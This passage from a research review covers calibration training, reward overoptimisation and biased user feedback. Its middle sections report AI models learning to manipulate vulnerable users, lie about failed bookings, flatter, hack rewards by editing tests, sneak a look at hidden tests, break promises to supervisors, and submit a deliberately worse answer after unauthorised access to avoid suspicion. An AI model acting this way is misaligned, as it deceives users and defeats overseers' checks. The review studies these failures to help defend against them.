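Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They also trained a separate copy on 15,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained another model to predict whether the answers of a model given ordinary right-or-wrong training were correct. The table shows results on the training subject and on other kinds of question.

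| Training subject | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | The same, plus a confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | No training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
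| Mathematics | Right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | The same, plus a confidence model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

After right-or-wrong training on HotpotQA, the ECE of 0.37 equals the share of wrong answers, which suggests that the model stated nearly full confidence almost every time. RLCR largely fixed this, though accuracy fell by about one point. However, the model could have reached a low ECE by stating 62% confidence for every answer. That would give a Brier score of about 0.235, and RLCR scored 0.21, so most of its improvement came from lowering confidence overall, and the rest from giving lower confidence to the answers more likely to be wrong. On unfamiliar subjects, the model's confidence was still far from accurate after RLCR, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted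 each other.

RLCR also has the model analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but the reward improves calibration more than the analysis does. Adding the analysis to the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward only lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the average output from 249 tokens to 113.

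Stating confidence more accurately can also improve the accuracy of a model's answers. When the RLCR model answered each question several times, weighting its answers by their stated confidence gave more accurate results than a majority vote.

### Deliberate wrong answers

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with several rewards to test whether models learn the exploits that the mathematics predicts. As expected, the model's accuracy fell almost to zero when the reward was the Brier score or log loss alone.

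Doubling the Brier penalty caused a subtler failure, in which the model gave up on questions where it had least to gain from trying. Compared with a right-or-wrong reward, the doubled penalty lowered accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs from 63% to 53% on easy questions, from 43% to 23% on medium ones and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. With some of the unsafe rewards, the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

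The same doubled penalty did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems and reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. The theory shows when a deliberate error earns a higher reward, but not whether a model will learn to make one during training. A reward that combined features of Brier and log loss cannot be exploited in theory, yet on the second set of problems it left the model with 33% accuracy on easy questions, compared with 53% for the right-or-wrong reward.

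Some safe rewards penalise a confidence that is 20 points too high more than one that is 20 points too low, and others do the reverse. The models' average confidence mostly shifted towards the error penalised less, so developers can choose a reward that favours caution.

### Reasoning and several answers

RLCR may also slow learning on hard questions. At a stated confidence q, raising the chance of a right answer by one percentage point increases the expected reward by 0.02q, compared with 0.01 under the right-or-wrong reward. At 10% confidence (q = 0.1), the incentive to improve is a fifth as strong.

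In *RL-ARC* (October 2026), Lee and Lee tried to recover the lost accuracy by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. When the answer is right, the reward falls if the two confidences differ. When the answer is wrong, the reward falls as the model's confidence in its reasoning rises. They trained two models on mathematics and tested them on mathematics and other subjects.

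| Model | Reward | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Right-or-wrong | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | Right-or-wrong | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
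| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |

RL-ARC lacks RLCR's guarantee that truthful confidence earns the most reward. If both extra penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right would earn the most by stating 40%. This distortion doesn't seem to explain the improvement, though, because the penalty for wrong answers alone lowered the ECE on other subjects from 0.20 to 0.15, and that penalty doesn't change which stated confidence earns the most.

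Some questions call for several answers. A patient's symptoms may fit three illnesses, for example, and a single diagnosis leaves out the other two. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (March 2026), Puri, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers, each with its own confidence, such as 40% for tuberculosis and 30% each for pneumonia and bronchitis. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty.

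On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, this produced an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 from sampling an ordinary RLCR model three times. Confidence in the first answer remained accurate, with an ECE of 0.01, but the share of first answers that were right fell from 55% to 43%. On HotpotQA, the ECE for the first answer rose from 0.13 to 0.31. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time.

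Models trained with calibration rewards also tend to repeat the same few confidence values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that this repetition persists throughout training, so models rarely try other values. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand improved the results of all five reinforcement learning methods tested. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) attributes the problem to writing confidence as text, and instead reads it from the model in a form that training can adjust directly.

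### Correcting confidence after training

Developers can also adjust a model's confidence without retraining it. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number T chosen on held-out data. If a model scores one of two options 3 points higher than the other, that option gets a probability of 95%. Setting T to 2 reduces the gap to 1.5 points and the probability to 82%. The same option still ranks first, so accuracy doesn't change.

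A single T cannot correct a model that is overconfident about law and underconfident about chemistry. The method also works better on multiple-choice questions than on written answers, because a model can word the same fact in many ways and splits its probability among them. For stated confidence, developers can learn a simple conversion from labelled answers, much as they correct a judge's scores. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, the product can display 70%.

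The separate confidence model in Damani's experiments, a more elaborate correction, matched or nearly matched RLCR on the training subject but did worse on other subjects. A developer whose product handles a narrow, stable range of questions may therefore not need to retrain the model.

### Who decides whether an answer is right?

RLCR requires every answer to be marked correct or incorrect, which a program can do only for some tasks. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes defining correctness and confidence for open-ended writing as an open challenge. A travel plan can have the right train times but send the user to a closed museum, so it is unclear what 70% confidence in the plan would mean.

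AI judges work well when they only have to compare a short answer with a known one. In *BaseCal* (2026), a judge doing this disagreed with human annotators on only 1 of 100 answers. Without a known answer, the model also learns from the judge's errors. RLCR trains the model's stated confidence, q, to match the probability that the judge accepts the answer, whether or not the judge is right. The judge from the previous section accepts 95% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones, so an answer with a 50% chance of being right has a 67.5% chance of being accepted. RLCR would therefore train the model to state 67.5% confidence in that answer.

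Hedging can also affect the judge's verdict. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing their content. Llama 3 8B's accuracy in judging correct GPT-4 answers fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, even though it was given the correct answer. The 70-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%, and human judges ignored the phrases. A judge with this bias would teach a model to sound sure, so developers should remove expressions of confidence from answers before having them judged.

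Leng and colleagues do this in one of their two methods for training without correctness labels. A reward model scores the answer with the stated confidence removed, and the method adds

2 × (score − recent average score) × (stated confidence − 0.5).

At 90% stated confidence, an answer that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8, and one that scores 1 point below average loses 0.8. This adjustment lowered calibration error in tests. But it is linear in stated confidence, so a model maximizes its reward by stating 100% for every answer it predicts will score above average and 0% for the rest. The adjustment can teach a model to tell better answers from worse ones, but it doesn't train the model to state 70% confidence when its answers are correct 70% of the time.

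Another option is to measure how consistent the model's answers are. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and uses the size of each group as the confidence. On three benchmarks, this worked better than the confidence that five commercial models stated. Checking the result still requires correct answers, and a model that repeats the same misconception every time will appear certain.

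### Do users reward a confident tone?

User approval is a poor substitute for correctness. In one experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) trained models on correctness instead of human approval. The answers became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On reading questions, the models had learned to find the right answer but not to explain it convincingly.

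Users also treat a plain statement as a confident one. *Relying on the Unreliable* had 25 people play a trivia game in which they could trust an AI's answer or look it up. They trusted plain and emphatic answers nearly 90% of the time, and looked up about 90% of the hedged ones. In another test, the AI was wrongly certain five times in the first 20 rounds and well calibrated afterwards. Players made the right choice in 86% of the later rounds, compared with 98% for players whose AI had been wrongly doubtful. A rating collected straight after an answer would not capture this lasting harm from overconfidence.

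Hedging helps users decide but can make them trust the answer less. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which hedges such as "I'm not sure" made users' own answers more accurate. The hedges also lowered users' confidence in the model's answer and their willingness to act on it, but not their opinion of the model's honesty or competence. However, an earlier study cited in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that suitable expressions of uncertainty raised trust, satisfaction and performance.

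Hedges need to be accurate too. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges placed on exactly the wrong answers. Users' acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of right answers barely changed. When the AI decided what to hedge, about three in ten of its hedges fell on right answers, and acceptance of those answers dropped from 87% to 49%.

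The perfectly placed hedges helped users avoid mistakes, but they also lowered the total number of answers users accepted. Training that uses acceptance as the reward would therefore tend to remove the hedges.

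## What do models learn when feedback can be gamed?

When users prefer plain statements, a model that drops accurate hedges earns a higher reward but becomes less useful. Still, training on the same imperfect reward often improves a model at first. Whether the harm eventually outweighs the benefit depends on how far the training goes and how easily the model's outputs can mislead the evaluator.

### Why optimisation first helps and then harms

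Tracking the true quality of a model's answers throughout training would take an enormous number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, and treated this "gold" model's scores as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

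The gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. Researchers call this overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, the gold score followed

- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, and
- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one.

The early gains depend mostly on α, and β determines how quickly they shrink. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers, and falls back to zero when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

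Simple random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. As the proxy score rises, true quality will then rise by half as much on average, so harder selection will still produce better answers. Quality can fall only if the errors behave differently, for example if they are larger on unusual answers. A reward model trained on ordinary answers may learn to score a short explanation above none, then keep adding points as the explanation grows to ten paragraphs.

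Larger proxies and more data led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point, so it was no more prone to overoptimisation.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

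More feedback helps less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The attainable gain grew roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. While K is below log M, letting the policy move further improves it. Beyond that point the comparisons hold too little information to support further gains, and the policy risks overoptimising. When data is the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the gain by only about 12%. Doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion.

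This weakens the case for expecting millions of free user signals to make up for their poor quality. The experimental conditions were also more favorable than real ones, because the gold model itself made the comparisons and any errors in them were random. If users err consistently, for example by favoring flattery, more clicks would only reinforce the error.

### Simulated users who reward the wrong answer

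The curves show how much quality is lost, but the behavior that causes the loss depends on the feedback. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes padding, flattery and made-up reasoning as complementary ways to push the reward away from true quality. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether user approval could teach a model worse behavior than these.

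The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave some of the conversations a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings with KTO, which needs only ratings of individual conversations, and then collected new conversations with the updated model. They repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also simulated most of the users, but GPT-4o mini simulated them in one setting where Llama was not realistic enough.

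The conversations covered four settings and had about 128,000 different openings in all. In each setting, some harmful or dishonest answer earned more approval than a good one.

| Setting | Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user feels drawn to something harmful, such as drugs, theft or violence | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with advice on how to do it |
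| Booking | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error the user can't see | Anything but news of the error | To claim the booking had worked, talk the user out of the trip or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Going ahead, because the user then has a good experience and rates later answers higher | To leave out the risks so that the user would go ahead |
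| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model was almost entirely harmless at first, except for some of its advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because KTO has no special way of exploring new strategies. The model has to produce a slightly worse answer by chance, which high ratings then reinforce. A different training method gave similar results in early tests, as one would expect if the feedback is the cause.

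### How a model singles out 2% of users

The first experiments assumed that every user would reward a bad answer. That is reasonable for the booking errors, which no user could see, but not for therapy conversations, where many people would welcome a hard truth. The team therefore split the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, approved of harmful encouragement. The others were independent and gave sensible feedback.

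Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The team showed this using pairs of openings that differed only in the user's character. The model identified vulnerable users even when their descriptions didn't mention gullibility, and the effect showed little sign of fading as the vulnerable group got smaller.

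A small group of users is enough because a model can earn more reward by treating them differently. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 users approve only of encouragement and the rest approve only of sensible advice. A model that gives everyone sensible advice satisfies 98% of them. To satisfy the other 2% as well, it has to tell the groups apart, and it loses no approval from the other 9,800 users by doing so. Williams and colleagues point out that personalisation works the same way. The same ability lets a model adjust its tone to a beginner.

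The team also let one of the trained models reason in a private scratchpad before answering, although it had not used one in training. The reasoning almost never led the model to reconsider its harmful advice. It usually justified the advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, and often showed a willingness to deceive users for their supposed benefit. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so this is weak evidence that the model planned to manipulate anyone. But the result suggests that training on outcomes can distort a model's explanations as well as its behaviour.

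### Safety data, filters and tests that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first was to mix examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly.

The second approach had GPT-4o mini read the conversations and veto any in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. The team tried a plain instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff, and a version that used the vetoed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

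In the booking setting, filtering led the model to stop lying about bookings and instead discourage users from making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This was subtler because a user who stayed home might never learn that the tool had failed, while one given a false confirmation would find out at the airport.

The filters failed for different reasons in different settings. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge detected and removed most of the harmful answers, but the model still learned to be harmful from the borderline cases that got through. In the booking and advice settings, the judge often failed to detect the harm.

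Standard tests were little better at detecting the harmful behavior. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity, even when every user in training had been exploitable. When only 2% of users had been exploitable, the scores showed no difference. Adding safety data made some models look safer on these tests but hardly changed how they treated therapy users.

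All of these experiments used simulated users. The researchers chose settings where they expected problems and wrote the instructions that made the users exploitable. They also acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. The results show that approval can teach a safety-trained model to manipulate people, but not how often real users would reward such behaviour. Running the therapy experiment on real people would have been hard to justify. The closest evidence from real people comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in which models learned to persuade evaluators that wrong answers were right.

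Llama-3-8B was also a weak model by current standards. The same harm emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result was not limited to one model, but these models also date from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o update suggests that approval from real users can make a much larger model flatter them, though flattery is far milder than encouraging someone to take drugs.

The best evidence on newer models concerns automated graders. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models in four games with built-in loopholes, including one where the model could tamper with its own reward, and found that the models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same test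 set-up. The model sometimes hid code in its early submissions to reveal what secret tests contained. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Do models learn to seek the grader's approval?

A model can cheat out of habit. If skipping a difficult test once raised its reward, it may keep skipping difficult tests without representing the grader at all. A reward-seeking model forms a belief about what its grader rewards and acts on that belief, even when its users or developers want something else. Reward-seeking is broader than a habit because the model can find a new exploit for each grader, whereas a habit may fail when the task changes. A reward-seeking model can also behave perfectly for as long as the grader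 rewards good behaviour, which makes it hard to distinguish from a model that does the right thing for its own sake.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. Capable models tend to suspect a test when a claim about the grader appears in the prompt, so the team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained models on thousands of invented news articles, memos and manuals that treated the claim as fact. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI model acting on it, so the models had no example to imitate.

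A model that writes more for-loops after learning that the grader likes them may have inferred that users like them too, so a single false belief would not show which of the two it is following. The team therefore trained two copies of each model. They trained one on text saying that the grader preferred for-loops and users preferred list comprehensions, a more compact way to write the same code, and the other on text saying the reverse. If the first copy uses for-loops in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap of 50 percentage points shows how far the model leans towards the grader. The gap would be negative if the model followed its users.

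To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party each time on short programming tasks, but on three other tests the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's lean towards graders. The change in the gap from one version of a model to another is therefore better evidence than the size of the gap in a single version.

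They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points during a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. When the conflict was between two of the other parties, the gap in how often the models sided with each changed comparatively little.

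To test honesty, the documents claimed either that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish its coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the model had read that the grader rewards | Early version | Late version |
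|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did when it believed the grader wanted results. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its word, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task finished. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify a regulatory report, its belief about what the grader wanted again made little difference in the early version and a large difference in the late one. A developer who saw the late version act honestly would have reason to ask whether it would stay honest without a grader.

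Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded two models for passing programming tests until they learned to edit the tests. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average lean towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 points. In Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which seemed to have absorbed the cheating less deeply, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had probably learned something more general than how to edit them.

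Most of these tests were short coding tasks, and the trend during training comes from a single run of one model. In a LessWrong post, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the trend with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards, but found no such effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model may only mean that the method was poorly tuned. The effect is well supported for o3 but is still an open question for other models.

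Newer models show signs of being aware of their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check, and that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of grading in about 5% of training episodes where the model had not mentioned it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account for OpenAI's alignment blog, distinguishes being aware of a grader from obeying it.

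### Why varied training might make it worse

More varied training is the usual way to correct a model that has learned the wrong lesson, but it would not expose a model that seeks reward. In one well-known experiment, an agent had to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for coins. Moving the coin would expose that mistake, but a reward-seeking model could work out what earned a reward in each new level.

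*Physics of RL*, a post built around a simple mathematical model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Training a model on more kinds of task gives it less practice at the skills specific to each kind, but may not reduce its practice at predicting what the grader will check. Suppose a developer can run 100,000 training attempts. If they are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, the model gets 10,000 attempts at each kind. If they are spread over 1,000 kinds, it gets only 100. But if the habit of predicting what the grader will check carries over from task to task, all 100,000 attempts can reinforce it in both cases.

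In the post's model, the AI either reasons about the reward or doesn't on each attempt, and it can eventually master every task either way. As the number of environments grows, reward-seeking prevails if it gives the AI an initial advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes to prevail. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where it prevails and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line.

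Both conditions are open to doubt. Readers of the post pointed out that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks and has nothing to do with pleasing a grader, so variety may favour honest general skills just as much. One reader argued that if a model needs the ordinary skill anyway, thinking about the grader is extra work that training should remove. The simple model also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't improve performance with reward-seeking, an assumption its author calls probably unrealistic. The o3 experiment compared earlier and later stages of one run, so it can't separate the effect of variety from that of more training.

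Better measurements could help settle such arguments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 3 December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures in reinforcement learning that make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. One reason is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting a loophole is acceptable in this case. A model that exploits the loophole is then following instructions, so rewarding it does less to teach it to defy its developers. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that inoculation prompting can help but does not always prevent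 bad behaviour in other situations.

### How well do the remedies work?

Giving a gameable signal less weight, or limiting how far it can move the model, has the most evidence but also the clearest drawback. Meta's chatbot said needless goodbyes less often when hearts had a smaller weight, but it also gained fewer hearts. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty improved the proxy score at a given distance from the starting model but not the gold score, so it worked no better than stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. By contrast, *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that a well-tuned KL penalty kept training stable, while a method that rewards varied output without tying the policy to the original model often overoptimised. The safe distance differed between model sizes, so a developer can't copy the setting from a smaller model.

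A limit on the average distance also gives little protection to small groups of users. Suppose a model changes drastically with 2% of its users, by a KL divergence of 10, which is about how far choosing the best of 60,000 answers moves a policy. If the model doesn't change at all with the rest, the average is only 0.2, which would look like a very cautious update. Developers could instead measure the distance separately for different kinds of user, if they know which kinds to look for.

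Combining several signals should help when their errors differ. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which groups of reward models, or deliberately pessimistic scores, reduced overoptimisation. But reward models that learned from the same clicks will share the faults of those clicks. A signal from a different source, such as the internal testers' conversations at Meta, is more useful. The vetoes in the booking experiment show the limit of this approach. Users and the judge rejected different things, and training produced an answer that neither rejected. Each added signal leaves fewer such answers, but a capable model will search for those that remain.

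Waiting for the outcome before collecting feedback has the strongest argument behind it but the least evidence. A passenger who rates the chatbot after the flight will know whether the ticket existed, and Cursor applies the same principle when it measures how much code users keep. But a delay helps only if the later signal reflects the user's real interests. In the advice experiment, users gave feedback after acting on the chatbot's advice, and the model still learned to steer them into harmful acts that felt good in the short term. Users might have rated the same advice poorly years later, but no company could wait that long to update its model.

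A longer delay before rating could give a model more opportunity to influence the rater. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no more harm than in short ones, but training was too unstable for this result to be reassuring.

Human audits have caught problems that automatic measures missed, as when OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was off about the GPT-4o update. How well audits work depends on which conversations the auditors read. If 2% of conversations involve vulnerable users, a random sample of 100 will include only two of them on average, and has a 13% chance of including none. Public test questions may contain none of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, so auditors need conversations like those the model trained on, which usually only the developer has. Auditors can also give the model the same request from two users who differ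 in one trait and compare the answers, as Williams and colleagues did. This doesn't require a large sample, but the auditors have to think of the right trait.

Reading the model's reasoning helps only partly. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of their transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. An auditor is also a kind of grader, so a reward-seeking model may behave well because it recognises an audit. Training two copies of a model on opposite beliefs partly avoids this problem, since the model doesn't have to be told what the test is about. Højmark and colleagues suggest doing this at intervals during training, because a sudden rise in the gap between the copies could be an early sign that the grader is rewarding something the developers didn't intend, though they haven't yet shown that the sign would appear early enough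 to be useful.

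## Who supplies the feedback, on what terms, and can they corrupt it?

A model trained on user reactions learns from the people who react, and they may want something different from everyone else. Suppose a chatbot's daily users mostly like long answers and are ten times as likely to rate an answer as occasional users, who mostly like short ones.

| | Daily users | Occasional users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
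| Number of users | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Prefer long answers | 1,600 (80%) | 2,400 (30%) | 4,000 (40%) |
| Give a rating | 200 (10%) | 80 (1%) | 280 (2.8%) |
| Ratings that favour long answers | 160 | 24 | 184 (66%) |

Most users prefer short answers, but 66% of the ratings favour long ones. Collecting ten times as many ratings in the same way would not change that share.

Weighting can correct this. Each rating from a daily user stands for 10 people and each rating from an occasional user for 100, so the weighted share is (160 × 10 + 24 × 100) / 10,000, or 40%. In training, developers can scale each rating's effect on the update by the same weights. Weighting reduces precision because the result depends heavily on the 80 occasional users. The 280 weighted ratings are about as informative as 140 from a random sample.

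Weighting works only if the raters in each group are typical of it. Suppose the occasional users who want long answers rate more often because the current short ones annoy them, so that 48 of the 80 ratings favour long answers. The weighted share is then 64%, and the developer still draws the wrong conclusion.

A developer can instead choose users at random and ask them for feedback. This stops enthusiasts from volunteering, but people can still ignore the request. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) warns that asking also introduces bias, because it persuades some people to respond who would not have clicked a button and irritates others. A high response rate limits the bias. If 90% of a random sample respond and 40% of those prefer long answers, then between 36% and 46% of the whole sample must prefer them.

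### Who gives feedback?

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely to have clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written a comment. Both associations were weak. Among the roughly 80 people who had given no feedback through the interface, the most common reason was not knowing that they could (35%). Those who wrote comments mostly wanted to improve the system's performance, and few wrote to raise a social or ethical concern.

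Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey can't show how common it is to give feedback, because they recruited partly on AI forums and screened other participants with a question about feedback. In the final sample, 84% had given some.

People who finish surveys also tend to be heavier users. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 81% of those who completed a long questionnaire about chatbots used them daily, compared with 29% of those who stopped partway. The two groups' satisfaction with ChatGPT did not differ significantly, but only 20 of those who stopped had rated it, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

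The mix of people who react can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that signs of the chatbot undermining users' judgement became more common during 2025. The paper warns that rated conversations may over-represent problems. As models make fewer simple mistakes, people have fewer of them to complain about, so other problems make up a larger share of the feedback even if they haven't become more frequent.

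### Can developers correct for silence?

Selection bias is hardest to correct when users' satisfaction affects whether they respond. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system whose ratings suggested a quality of 34%, while a statistical correction put it at 83%. To test such corrections against a known quality level, they simulated ratings for 10,232 AI answers, 62.5% of which GPT-4 had scored as good. In the simulation, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied users on the same topic.

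| Method | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|
| Counting the ratings | 26% |
| Weighting by topic | 38% |
| Adding assumptions about how often people respond | 55% (95% interval 38–72%) |

Weighting by topic helped only a little because dissatisfied users were also over-represented within each topic. The best method assumed, with some leeway on both figures, that satisfied users rate about 7% of answers and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond. In 50 simulations, its interval always contained the true value but was typically 40 points wide.

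The test favored this method because the assumed 7% was also the average response rate of satisfied users in the simulation. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that operators can get both assumptions from an ordinary dashboard, but the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up depends on both how many users are unhappy and how readily they click. When the researchers made unhappy users no more likely to respond than happy ones, the estimate based on these assumptions was off by 12.5 points, while topic weighting was almost exactly right.

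Implicit feedback raises the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues train one model to estimate the chance that a user liked an answer and another to estimate the chance that the user would have acted on it, for example by copying the text. If the first estimate is 60% and users copy only 10% of the similar answers they like, a missing copy lowers the estimate to 57%. If they copy 90%, it falls to 13%. The method produced better reward models on simulated feedback, but its guarantee holds only if both estimates are right. A copy rate of 6% could mean that users liked 60% of answers and copied 10% of those, or that they liked 10% and copied 60% of those. Asking a small random sample of users whether they liked the answers would help distinguish these cases.

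### What developers do with chats and ratings

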